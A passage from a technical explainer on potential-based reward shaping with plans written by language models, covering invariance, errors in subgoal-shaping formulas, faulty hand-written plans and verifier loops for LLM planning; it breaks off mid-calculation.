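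Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state, often learns from old records as well. Early in training, the agent may have reached the cell without following the plan and mostly turned right. Later, it may have reached the cell by following the plan and mostly turned left. In the combined records, most of the 0.505 deductions then fall on left turns, so turning left looks worse than it is. Bhambri and colleagues use Q-learning with potentials for states rather than pairs. Their state descriptions also include facts such as whether the agent has picked up the key, so the agent can see what the potential depends on.

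### Scores from a language model

Hounwanou and colleagues apply the invariance theorem to potentials that a language model supplies. Their potential Φ(s, g) is the model's progress score for state s and subgoal g, multiplied by a constant c. According to their proposition, every best policy with shaping is also a best policy for the original task, however wrong the scores are, as long as the potential is bounded and the next subgoal depends only on the state and the current subgoal. They contrast this with systems in which the model writes reward code, where a mistake can change the best policy.

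Hounwanou and colleagues checked the result on a problem with three states and γ = 0.9. Going forward twice leads from the first state to the third, where the task ends with a reward of 1. The only other action gives a reward of −0.1 and sends the agent back to the first state. The best policy is to go forward twice, which has a value of 0.9. They compared all four fixed policies under four potentials: 0 everywhere, 1 everywhere, a potential with its sign flipped, and an adversarial potential with values 10 to 20 times the base reward. Going forward twice was the best policy under each potential, with values of 0.90, 0.71, 1.40 and −5.05, respectively.

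The second of these values doesn't match the theorem. A potential of 1 everywhere should lower the value by 1, from 0.9 to −0.1. The printed 0.71 equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is γ² × 1, so the check must have included the final state's potential. This was harmless for the four potentials tested, but a constant potential of −2 would have changed the answer. Finishing would be worth 0.9 + 2 − 1.62 = 1.28, less than the 1.53 from moving between the first two states forever. With a final potential of zero, finishing is worth 2.9 and is clearly the better choice. The language model's scores are never negative, so they can't cause this exact failure, but the proposition is meant to cover every bounded potential.

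A bigger problem arises when the subgoal changes. The three-state check has no subgoals, so it couldn't have exposed this. In the algorithm that Hounwanou and colleagues print, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g)

with the same subgoal g in both terms. Only afterwards does the program test whether the agent has completed g and, if so, move on to the next subgoal g'. At the following step, the program subtracts Φ(s', g') instead of the Φ(s', g) that it added. If the change happens after step t, the two terms don't cancel, and the agent keeps

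γ^{t+1} [Φ(s_{t+1}, g) − Φ(s_{t+1}, g')]

When the agent has just completed g, a good score for g is close to 1. The score for the next subgoal is usually much lower, because the agent has only begun to work on it. The leftover is then close to the discounted value of c, so the formula gives a bonus for each completed subgoal, whether or not the subgoal is useful.

Hounwanou and colleagues' language model wrote a plan with a useless subgoal, "Turn left to face the wall". To see how such a line could change the best policy, suppose that c = 1 and that the agent can reach a goal worth 1 on its tenth action. The plan is to touch the far wall first and then go to the goal. The wall is ten actions away in the other direction, and the goal is 20 actions from the wall. For simplicity, let the score be 0 until the agent completes the subgoal and 1 afterward, and let the potential be zero at the end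 of the episode.

| Route | Task reward, discounted | Left over from shaping | Total with the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.99⁹ = 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Far wall first, then the goal | 0.99²⁹ = 0.75 | 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 | 1.65 |

The agent should now visit the wall. It would have been safe with the formula

F = γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g)

in which g' is the subgoal in force after the step. The state and the subgoal together now act as one larger state, and the original proof applies to it without any change. Touching the wall earns γ × 0 − 0 = 0, the detour is worth 0.75, and going straight to the goal is best again.

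In the program, this means moving the line that computes the shaping reward below the lines that update the subgoal, including those that request a new plan. This requires no additional queries, because the next step needs the score of the new state under the new subgoal anyway. Hounwanou and colleagues ran their own training with shaping switched off, so their runs don't show how either formula performs.

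The repaired formula can penalize the agent for completing a subgoal. Suppose the agent's score for picking up the key is 0.9 just before it picks up the key, and its score for opening the door is 0.2 just after. With c = 1, the shaping reward for this correct action is 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.70. This penalty doesn't change the best policy, but adding the number of completed subgoals to the score would avoid it. The potential would then rise from 0.9 to 1.2, and the action would earn 0.29. As long as the larger state includes the count, the new score is still a potential over that state, so the best policy still doesn't change.

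### The best policy and the policy the agent reaches

Invariance doesn't guarantee that the agent finds an optimal policy. As Hounwanou and colleagues note, a bad potential can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment and slow the agent's learning without bound.

For a learner that keeps its values in a table, Murphy cites a proof that shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ. A wrong plan therefore gives the learner wrong initial estimates, which enough experience will correct, but the amount needed may be more than the agent gets. In the corridor with potentials of 100 and −100, the right first step is better than the wrong one by only 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, while single shaping rewards are as large as 100. A learner whose estimates are off by one per cent of that size can't tell which step is better. If training ends before the estimates improve,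 the wrong plan will have determined what the learner does, even though the best policy is the same as it would be without the plan.

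## Why can a faulty plan slow learning?

A wrong potential acts like wrong starting estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note first published in 2003, proved this for Q-learning by comparing two learners. The shaped learner receives shaping rewards and starts all its estimates at zero. The unshaped learner receives only the task's rewards, but its estimates for the actions in each state s start at Φ(s).

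Suppose both learners move from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1, and the task gives no reward. Each learner moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. With γ = 0.99, the shaped learner's target is a shaping reward of 0.99 plus 0.99 × 0, and the unshaped learner's is 0 + 0.99 × 1, so both estimates rise by 0.099. Wiewiora showed by induction that the two tables keep changing by the same amounts as long as the learners have the same experiences. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing the actions in its current state behaves the same with either table.

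Correcting a wrong estimate can take a lot of experience. Suppose a plan gives a potential of 1 to a state from which the agent can earn nothing, and each of the five actions there leads to a state whose estimate is correctly zero. Each try removes a tenth of the remaining error, so one action needs 22 tries before its estimate falls below 0.1. The state's estimate is the highest of its actions' estimates, so the agent has to correct all five, which takes 110 tries. Part of the error also spreads to the states that lead there, and their estimates need correcting too.

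An agent tends to correct its overestimates because it visits those options more, but it avoids options it underestimates, so those errors last longer. An agent that picks one of five actions at random 5% of the time tries a particular unpromising action about once in 100 visits. Wiewiora warns that when the starting values are below the true ones, the time needed to find the goal at all can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, high starting values keep that growth polynomial. A plan that leads the wrong way can cause both errors, since it raises the potential along a useless route and leaves the useful one at zero.

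The proof covers Q-learning and related methods that store their values in a table. PPO and A2C use neural networks instead, so for them the equivalence is only a helpful analogy.

### How far ahead the learner has to look

Good guidance helps because it shows the agent sooner whether an action was right. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) defines the reward horizon as the number of decisions before accurate feedback arrives. If the horizon is H, an agent can find the best current action by comparing all possibilities over the next H steps, and the differences in reward are large enough to detect with a reasonable number of samples.

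Laud and DeJong analyse a simple algorithm that does this in each state it needs to know about. With five actions that each have one fixed outcome, it has to compare 5^H sequences, so the work grows with the horizon as steeply as it does for random search in the ten-action task. The work also depends on how many states a good policy is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states.

They also tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used a good shaping reward and varied only how long the agent waited for it. Averaged over ten runs, the walker first covered 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with shaping at every action, 2,700 with shaping at every fifth action, 4,500 with shaping at every fifteenth, and 7,000 without shaping.

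A wrong plan also gives the agent earlier rewards, but they're inaccurate, so the agent still needs a long horizon. Suppose the first subgoal in a plan is to pick up a useless object, which raises the potential from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, picking it up gives a reward of 0.99, and each later step gives −0.01. After n more steps, the discounted total is 0.99^(n+1), so half of the false bonus remains after 68 steps. An agent that can't yet estimate rewards that far ahead will treat the detour as worthwhile.

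Even a correct potential doesn't tell the learner that it could stop looking so far ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore change the discount factor as well as the reward:

r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s')  and  γ̃ = λγ

Here h(s') is a guess at the value of the next state, and λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the agent solves the original task. At λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that.

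Their main theorem splits the trained policy's shortfall on the original task into two parts:

shortfall = regret + bias

The regret comes from solving the shortened task imperfectly, and it is easier to reduce when the horizon is short. The bias arises because the shortened task isn't quite the original one. If the guess is within ε of the true best value in every state, then

bias ≤ [(1 − λγ) ÷ (1 − γ)]² × ε

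A common measure of the horizon is 1 ÷ (1 − discount factor), so the fraction in brackets is the old horizon divided by the new one. For γ = 0.99:

| λ | New discount factor | Horizon in steps | Largest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 0, because the guess has no effect |
| 0.95 | 0.9405 | 17 | 35ε |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 2 | 2,550ε |

The bound is a worst case, but it shows that an error can do more harm when the learner relies more on its guidance. Adding the same constant to every guess has no effect, so only the differences between the guesses for different states need to be accurate.

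Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states in which the agent should always move right. One guess they gave the agent was the values of a policy that moves at random. This policy performs badly, but its values rise in the same direction as the best policy's, and the agent found the best policy with λ = 0.5. Another guess, the values of a short-sighted policy, had the wrong trend and led the agent to a worse policy at the same λ. Raising λ towards 1 during training remedies this, because the agent relies on the guess early on but ends up solving the original task.

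Cheng and colleagues compared this shortened-horizon method with ordinary potential-based shaping on simulated robots, with 30 runs each. On a reaching task with a sparse reward, the robot learned quickly with the shortened horizon but struggled with ordinary shaping, although both used the same distance-based guess. Overall, ordinary shaping did worse than the original reward. They attribute this partly to the learning algorithm's sensitivity to the size of the rewards.

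Ordinary shaping can still help. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) proved that certain choices of shaping reduce the number of samples needed by a learner that also seeks out unfamiliar states. But the gain depends on both the learner and the potential.

### Scale, offset and starting values

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a Q-learning agent can make use of its shaping rewards early in training. Suppose all its estimates start at Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action, its estimate rises only if

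R' > (1 − γ)Q₀

where R' is the task's reward plus the shaping reward. If the estimate rises, the agent prefers that action on its next visit. Shaping therefore works best when steps to a higher potential pass this test and other steps fail it.

In an experiment on a 25-by-25 grid, shaping failed with some starting estimates even though the potential used the true best values. With this potential, the shaping reward is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the guidance is perfect. When all estimates started at 1, trying even a best action lowered its estimate, so the agent had to try everything repeatedly. When they started at −1, a slightly bad action could also look like an improvement, so the agent might keep repeating whatever it tried first. Neither agent converged within 100,000 steps, while an agent whose estimates started at zero learned quickly.

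The scale of the potential matters most at the goal. In the small DoorKey room, using a plain count of subgoals as the potential gave the final action a reward of −1.099, even though it reached the goal. A Q-learning agent that starts from zero would lower its estimate for entering the goal the first time it succeeded. Dividing the count by three lowers the last potential from 2 to 0.667, so the action earns 0.901 − 0.667 = 0.234. The agent would then raise its estimate and be more likely to enter the goal again.

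Müller and Kudenko also add a constant to the potential of every non-final state. If a task gives −1 per step and γ is 0.95, a constant of −20 adds (0.95 − 1) × (−20) = 1 to each ordinary step and cancels the penalty. But the last step of an episode then receives an extra 20, even if the agent has only run out of time. They ran a grid experiment with this reward five times. Some agents with a well-chosen constant learned very quickly, but others kept returning to where an earlier episode had timed out.

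The constant also affected agents with neural networks. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, constants that raised the reward per step kept performance close to zero. Shaped agents with no constant, or with a constant that lowered the reward per step, learned faster than agents without shaping. Each result is an average of ten training runs.

*Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, by Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, points out that tuning the scale and testing different heuristics also take samples. Trying six scales to halve the training saves no samples overall. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites related work on an agent that mostly takes the action it rates best. How fast that agent learned depended on how optimistic its starting values were compared with the potential. Slow learning is therefore weak evidence that a plan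 is wrong, because a correct plan with an unsuitable scale can also slow learning.

### Tests with faulty hand-written plans

Researchers studied faulty plans long before language models could write plans. In *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Grzes and Kudenko (2008) introduced shaping from STRIPS plans and then added faults to the plans. Their agent moves through a 13-by-18 maze of rooms and halls, collects up to six flags and takes them to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward proportional to the number of flags collected and ends the episode, even if the agent has missed some. The shaping potential is the number of the latest plan step the agent has reached.

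The experiments used two table-based learners, with ten runs for each setting. SARSA learns only from the steps it takes, while DynaQ also learns a model of the environment and practises on simulated steps. Without shaping, SARSA never learned to collect more than one flag, and DynaQ collected 5.4 flags on average. With a correct 16-step plan, SARSA learned to collect all six flags in some runs, and DynaQ did so in all ten.

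Grzes and Kudenko also computed a value for each of the 448 combinations of room and collected flags, so that the potential rose along many routes instead of one. SARSA did worse with this extra guidance than with simpler kinds of shaping. In one run, it visited 202 of the combinations in the first 50 episodes, compared with 106 when it had a single plan. Grzes and Kudenko concluded that SARSA tried so many good routes that it settled for a short route with few flags before it had learned any of the good ones well.

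Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko used the same maze with SARSA and repeated each experiment ten times for 50,000 episodes. *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (2013) covers plans that leave out flags and plans that list flags the maze doesn't contain. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (2016) examines nonexistent flags in more detail.

In *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) used Q-learning in three other tasks, with ten runs of 500,000 steps for each method. In their Mario task, the agent needs two keys to open a door. In Household, it must find the right keys, open two doors and recharge. In Minecraft, it must make a series of tools before harvesting grass. They compared a linear potential, which rises by the same amount at each plan step, with an exponential one,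 which is multiplied by 32 each time.

| Fault | Task and plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Maze, one flag left out | Only DynaQ with plan-based shaping did better than the plan |
| Missing step | Mario, hidden key left out | Shaped agents learned the task, usually slightly faster than unshaped ones |
| Needless step | Maze, plan ignores a shortcut | Little or no harm |
| Needless steps | Household, ten useless steps at the start | Linear potential never succeeded; exponential potential did best |
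| Wrong order | Maze, flags in an inefficient order | Only DynaQ with an added potential for flags did better than the plan |
| Wrong order | Minecraft, agent told to gather more wood than it can carry | Linear potential succeeded in one run, unreliably; exponential potential succeeded in all ten |
| Unreachable step | Maze, plan uses a door that doesn't exist | Very harmful for SARSA; DynaQ came close to the best result |
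| Unreachable step | Maze, one to three nonexistent flags | SARSA stayed below the level it reached with a correct plan |

### Missing steps and wrong order

The harm from a missing step depends on whether the agent can finish the task without it. In Mario, the door won't open without the hidden key, so an agent can't earn the task's reward until it discovers the missing step. Plain Q-learning did this within 250,000 steps, even though the plan also sent shaped agents down a ladder that breaks after one use. In the flag maze, an agent that follows the incomplete plan gets five sixths of the full reward and has little reason to search for the last flag. A missing key in DoorKey would be like the Mario case, since every route to the goal requires the key.

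An inefficient order has much the same effect as a missing flag, because it leads the agent to settle for a good-enough solution. An impossible order is worse. The Minecraft plan tells the agent to collect four pieces of wood before using any, but the agent can carry only one. Müller and colleagues let their agent skip plan steps and get credit for later ones, and with the exponential potential it solved the task reliably after 150,000 steps. Plain Q-learning never solved it, and neither did Guan and colleagues' learner, which requires that at least one successful run follow the plan's order.

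### Needless steps

In the flag maze, the planner had no information about a door between two rooms, so its plan sent the agent the long way round. Once the agent found the door, its potential jumped from 6 to 9, so taking the shortcut earned a larger reward than an ordinary plan step.

The ten useless steps in Household did more damage because they came first and were easy to complete. If the linear potential counts completed plan steps and γ is 0.99, the potential after those ten steps is 10, and the agent loses 0.1 for every action that doesn't complete another step. Reaching the eleventh step earns 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, and the agent then loses 0.11 per action. With discounting, these losses cancel the gain after eight actions unless the agent reaches another step first. The gain from reaching the second step of a plan lasts 68 actions.

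This explains why agents with the linear potential learned to avoid the later steps. The useless steps did harm mainly because they raised the potential, and a correct plan of the same length would have a similar problem. With the exponential potential, the agent has 343 actions at every stage.

However, the exponential potential is very small early in a plan. If the goal is worth 1 and the plan has 15 steps, the potential after ten steps is 32⁻⁵, or about 0.00000003. An agent that stores its estimates in a table can still compare values this small. A neural network's errors would probably be larger than the differences between them, and Müller and colleagues tested this method only with tables.

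### Steps the agent can never reach

Unreachable steps did the most damage to SARSA in Grzes and Kudenko's maze. They had tried to limit the harm by letting an agent that leaves the plan keep the potential of the last plan step it reached. If they had set the potential of states outside the plan to zero, an agent stuck at step 6 would have received a penalty of 6 for looking for another route. But keeping the potential doesn't help the agent find that route, so SARSA had to search for it without guidance. DynaQ probably coped better because it could spread what it learned from a few successes through its simulated steps.

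An example from Efthymiadis and colleagues shows how one false step can disable the rest of a plan. The maze contains only flag A, but the plan begins by fetching flag C:

| Plan step | Where the agent should be | Flags it should hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Room C | None |
| 3 | Room C | C |
| 6 | Room A | C |
| 7 | Room A | C and A |
| 9 | Room D | C and A |

Every step from the third onwards requires flag C, so the agent can never match any of them. Its potential stops at 2, so it gets no shaping reward for picking up flag A, even though the plan includes that flag. A potential that counted the flags separately would still have rewarded the agent for picking up flag A.

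Their solution was to let the agent correct the plan during training. The agent counts how often it finds and fails to find each flag, and marks a flag as doubtful if the ratio of successes to failures drops below 0.3. The next time it enters the room where that flag should be, it systematically tries the actions available there. If it doesn't find the flag, a program deletes the flag from the domain model and computes a new plan. If the model is missing a flag, the program adds it when the agent happens to pick it up.

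After a few hundred episodes, the agent with these corrections did about as well as one with a correct plan. Without them, it was still doing worse when training ended. Results were similar for plans with up to eight nonexistent flags. The search requires a simulator, because the agent has to jump back to earlier positions, and it is easiest when one fault doesn't affect another. The experiments didn't include an agent with no plan, so they show that correcting a plan helps, but not whether the uncorrected plan was worse than none.

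### Giving up invariance for speed

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy by later deducting every reward it adds, but these deductions can also weaken the guidance. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) describes an agent that walks to the right place but fails to pick up a flag there. With potential-based shaping, the later deduction cancels the reward for getting there, so the agent's value estimate at the start shows no benefit from having gone the right way, as it would if the agent kept the reward.

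They therefore pay the agent at every step for being close to the plan and far along it. Being at the goal pays 1 per step, and being anywhere else pays at most Δ, which is less than 1. The best policy may change, but it still ends up at the goal if the discount factor is high enough. For a best policy that takes t₀ steps to get there, a sufficient condition is

γ > Δ^(1/(t₀ − 1))

With Δ = 0.5 and t₀ = 51, γ must be above 0.986. It can be lower if the rewards rise steadily on the way to the goal.

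Schubert and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to push a box across a table. They wrote the plan by hand for a version of the task without noise, but 10% of the robot's movements were random, so it couldn't just follow the plan. They trained 40 agents with each method. Some agents with the relaxed rewards succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes, while none with potential-based shaping or without shaping did so within 1,500. In an easier version, one of the 40 agents with potential-based shaping succeeded.

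The guarantee assumes that the agent can stay at the goal and keep collecting rewards there. In DoorKey, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. An agent that earned 0.5 per step for waiting beside the goal would collect about 32 over 100 steps after discounting, compared with at most 1 for entering it. This form of shaping would therefore teach the agent to wait even if the plan were perfect.

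Schubert and colleagues also warn that if a plan is wrong as a whole, the rewards are useless for exploration and may mislead the agent. Their robot's plan was wrong only in its details. It led in the right direction, and the agent could learn to deal with the noise. A plan that led to the wrong side of the table would keep rewarding the agent for staying there, and the higher reward at the goal would make no difference until the agent found it some other way.

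## How good are language models' plans, and does a verifier improve them?

Kudenko and colleagues deliberately put faults in their hand-written plans. Language models make mistakes of their own, and in 2024 they made them often. Bhambri and colleagues tested a verifier that year and found that it helped the models write more successful action-level plans but made many of their subgoal plans worse.

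### The verifier loop

Bhambri and colleagues generated plans in two ways. In the direct method, the language model receives one prompt and writes the whole plan. In the verifier loop, it gives one action at a time. If the verifier accepts the action, a program carries it out in the simplified task, describes the new state and prompts the model for the next one. If the verifier rejects the action, the agent stays where it is and the model gets a back-prompt.

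The paper prints the start of such an exchange for the small DoorKey room, where the model's first answer is to pick up a key that the agent isn't facing. The back-prompt explains the mistake, lists "turn right" and "turn left" as the possible actions, and notes that the model has already tried picking up the key. The model then answers "turn right", which makes the agent face the key.

In DoorKey, the other two grid tasks and Mario, the model has at most 30 steps and ten back-prompts per step. In Household and Minecraft, it has at most 20 steps and five back-prompts per step. For subgoal plans, the prompt also lists the subgoals accepted so far.

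### What four models achieved in 2024

Bhambri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B, running each model three times on each task. The action-level tasks were DoorKey; Empty-Random, where the agent walks to a goal in an empty room; and LavaGap, where it also has to avoid lava. The table lists the models that reached the goal, with the average length of their successful plans in brackets.

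| Task | Whole plan at once, unchecked | One action at a time, with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Empty-Random | GPT-3.5 (5), GPT-4o (5) | GPT-4o (4.3), Claude Haiku (13), Llama 3 (15.7), GPT-3.5 (20) |
| LavaGap | None | GPT-4o (13.3), GPT-3.5 (16), Llama 3 (20) |
| DoorKey | None | GPT-3.5 (15.2) |

Eight of the 12 pairs of model and task succeeded with the verifier, compared with two without it. Bhambri and colleagues write that all four models solved LavaGap, but their table has no result for Claude Haiku on that task.

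The averages seem to leave out failed runs. Llama 3's plans for LavaGap have a mean length of 20 actions and a standard deviation of 8.48, which matches two plans of 14 and 26 actions but can't come from three plans. An entry in the table therefore shows that a model reached the goal at least once, but not that it did so reliably. The plans were also sometimes longer than necessary. GPT-3.5 crossed the empty room in five actions when it wrote the whole plan at once, but took an average of 20 with the verifier.

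For subgoal plans, Bhambri and colleagues measured the share of subgoals that the plan reached. These are eight of their 12 comparisons:

| Task | Model | Direct | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Claude Haiku | 1 | 0.466 |
| Household | Llama 3 8B | 0.732 | 0.2 |
| Household | GPT-3.5 | 0.2 | 0.132 |
| Mario | Claude Haiku | 1 | 1 |
| Mario | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 0.665 |
| Minecraft | Claude Haiku | 1 | 0.75 |
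| Minecraft | Llama 3 8B | 0.665 | 0.5 |
| Minecraft | GPT-4o | No score | 1 |

The share fell in six of the eight comparisons. In Household, which has five subgoals, Claude Haiku went from 15 out of 15 over three runs to seven out of 15. GPT-3.5 only went from three to two, which could easily be chance. Even the large drops come from only three runs, and a run that gets stuck early loses all the later subgoals.

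Bhambri and colleagues conclude that a verifier can improve the plans if the domain model is easy to obtain. Their action-level results support this better than their subgoal results do. It's odd that a verifier can make plans worse, since a correct one would accept every step of a correct plan. The cause must be how the loop prompts for plans, the feedback it gives, or the rules it applies.

### Permitted moves that lead nowhere

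DoorKey has only five actions, and the back-prompt names the possible ones, so almost any model will end up with an executable plan. But the verifier doesn't check for progress, so the models could repeat permitted but useless actions until they ran out of steps.

The prompt printed for DoorKey makes this more likely because it describes the current maze but doesn't list earlier moves. Suppose the model answers "turn right" whenever the agent faces left, and "turn left" whenever it faces up. Both answers are permitted, so the agent turns back and forth for 30 steps unless the model varies its answer. In an empty room, an agent that makes only permitted moves may still reach the goal by chance. This is much less likely in DoorKey, where the shortest solution to the printed room takes 11 actions in the right order.

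Subgoal plans can also repeat steps without making progress. In the PDDL file for Mario, no action makes any fact false, so after the agent goes down the tube, it counts as being both upstairs and downstairs and can go down the tube again. A plan that goes down the tube 30 times therefore passes every check.

A plan whose steps can all be executed may still miss the goal, and how often this happens depends on the model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 40 solvable tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning patients to hospital beds. With its best prompt, GPT-4o wrote executable plans for 80% of the tasks and reached the goal in 77.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, wrote executable plans for 45% of the tasks when asked directly, but reached the goal in only 25%.

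*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a fuller check, which counts a plan as valid only if a program can read every action, each action's preconditions hold when it is taken, and the goal holds in the final state. A plan of thirty trips down the tube would meet the first two conditions but wouldn't reach the goal.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TGPO*, use a similar rule to train a language model to write subgoals for household robots. The reward for a list of subgoals is

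R = R_feas × R_comp

where R_feas is 1 if a planning program can find actions for every subgoal and 0 otherwise, and R_comp is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the whole plan does what the user asked. A feasible but pointless plan gets 1 × 0 = 0. The completion score is harder to compute than the feasibility test, because an instruction such as "Clean up the house for a festival gathering" doesn't specify a final state.

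A test at the end can reject a useless plan, but it doesn't show which steps were useless. A verifier could also reject any action that returns the agent to an earlier state. In a deterministic task, this never rules out the shortest plan, because the shortest plan never visits the same state twice. But after a wrong turn, the agent might have no permitted action left, so the program would have to back up and try another branch. The verifier would then be carrying out much of a search algorithm, and the language model would only suggest which branch to try first.

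### Checking and asking step by step

Bhambri and colleagues compare whole plans written without a verifier to plans written one step at a time with a verifier, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of writing step by step. To do that, they would also have needed to test step-by-step plans without a verifier and whole plans with one. The researchers themselves suspect that some models do better when they write the entire solution at once.

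Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' results make this plausible. They had the same models write complete plans and also act in a simulator, one action at a time. The best setup solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks with complete plans, but only 40% step by step. All four models did worse step by step, even with the simplest method of each kind:

| Model | Whole plan | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|
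| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 7.5% |

The simulator didn't prevent the models from planning ahead, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues allowed enough calls for a model to get the task description, write a complete plan and then carry it out. They think the models committed to single actions too confidently, before forming a complete plan. The models checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

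The comparison with Bhambri and colleagues' loop isn't perfect. Their program provides an updated maze or a list of accepted subgoals before each answer, and a forbidden action only leads to a back-prompt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu's models had to ask for the state, and a forbidden action ended the attempt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu's results show that asking a model for one step at a time can lower success considerably, but not how much of the drop in Household this explains.

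A verifier can check a complete plan rather than one step at a time. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a tool that does this for Blocksworld, a standard task in which a robot arm restacks blocks. The tool tests the plan without moving any blocks. If an action breaks a rule, it identifies the first such action and explains the problem, so the model can revise its plan.

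Testing each finished plan would have suited Claude Haiku in Household, where its direct plans reached every subgoal. A verifier could have accepted those plans unchanged and back-prompted the model only if a plan failed. This kind of check can't make a correct plan worse unless the verifier's rules are wrong.

### When the verifier has the wrong rules

The rules for Household seem wrong, because the PDDL file lets the robot charge only after opening the door, while in Bhambri and colleagues' description of the task the robot charges first.

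Suppose a language model proposes the order in the description. The verifier accepts the key step but rejects the charging step because the door is still closed. After a back-prompt, the model changes the plan to open the door, charge, and then go to the goal, and the verifier accepts it. If the real robot needs a charge before it can open the door, the verifier has made the model replace a correct plan with an impossible one. A test of the final state wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it relies on the same file as the verifier.

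The feedback on subgoal plans also has faults. In the Household exchange that Bhambri and colleagues print, the model first tries to open the door. The back-prompt contains a correct explanation, that the robot has no key, followed by an instruction to choose a valid action from a list. The list contains all four actions in the file, including the one the verifier has just rejected, although only picking up the key is permitted at that point.

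In the Minecraft exchange, the model has fetched and processed a piece of wood, made a stick, and now proposes making the ladder. The back-prompt reports that there is no plank and again lists every action as valid. Making a plank is the obvious next step, but the rules in the file don't allow it yet because the stick has used up the only processed piece of wood. The model first has to fetch more wood. A model that relies on these lists can waste several of its five back-prompts on one step.

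The DoorKey back-prompt, by contrast, lists only the possible actions. This difference may partly explain why the verifier helped action-level plans but often hurt subgoal plans, though Bhambri and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### What the rules cost, and who can write them

A verifier for action-level plans has to track the agent's position and direction, what it is carrying and whether the door is open. A verifier for subgoal plans is simpler because it only compares preconditions with a list of facts. The Household file has just four actions, so it is quick to type, but whoever writes such a file has to know how the environment works and remember everything that an action changes. It is easy to leave out an effect, as the Mario file shows.

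Language models can draft such rules. Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, used one to do this for Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting iron. They gave DeepSeek-V3 the research paper on Crafter and part of the game's source code, and the model extracted 22 subgoals and the requirements for each. For example, the agent needs wood and a table to make a wooden pickaxe, and the pickaxe to collect stone.

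Fan and colleagues compared the result with the game's rules and found that the dependencies agreed. The model also wrote notes on 86% of the game's objects and creatures, but left out arrows, paths and lava. Crafter is a favourable case because its rules are available in writing and in code, and Fan and colleagues call their reliance on such information a notable limitation. Somebody who knew the game also had to check the draft.

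*PDDLCoder* (2026) gives part of this checking to a language model. One agent drafts a PDDL file, the system generates a plan from it, and a second language-model agent checks the plan. The second agent sees a plain-language description of the task but not the file, so that it concentrates on whether the plan makes sense. In a puzzle with rings on pegs, for example, it can notice that the plan moves a ring from underneath another one, and its feedback helps the first agent repair the file.

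This kind of check is good at finding rules that permit too much, because the plan then contains an impossible move. A rule that forbids too much may leave no valid plan, and language models have been poor at detecting this. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included unsolvable tasks, and the models identified them as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts. If a faulty file makes the goal unreachable, a language model will probably write a plan anyway.

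Once a complete file exists, a language model is also less needed to write the plan. A classical planner, a program that searches possible sequences of actions, can work directly from the file. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that planners are useful in a narrow range of domains, while language models apply more widely. That may be true in general, but a planner could easily have solved their three subgoal tasks, whose files describe only four or five kinds of action. Its plans would have followed the file exactly, including the wrong order in Household. A language model with a verifier makes more sense when the rules are incomplete, because the model can then supply something the file leaves out.

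### Can a model check its own plans?

If a language model could check its own plans, nobody would need to write rules for checking them. It might be able to, because checking a plan step by step is usually easier than finding one. But the model produces the criticism in the same way as the plan, so the misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, in which language models made their plans worse by criticising them, while sound outside verifiers, which never accept a plan that breaks the rules, improved them. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues turned this into a general design called LLM-Modulo, which uses a language model to propose plans and relies on outside verifiers for their correctness.

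A short calculation shows what matters. Suppose a model writes a correct plan with probability p, and a checker accepts correct plans with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The model keeps writing new plans until the checker accepts one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted plan is correct is

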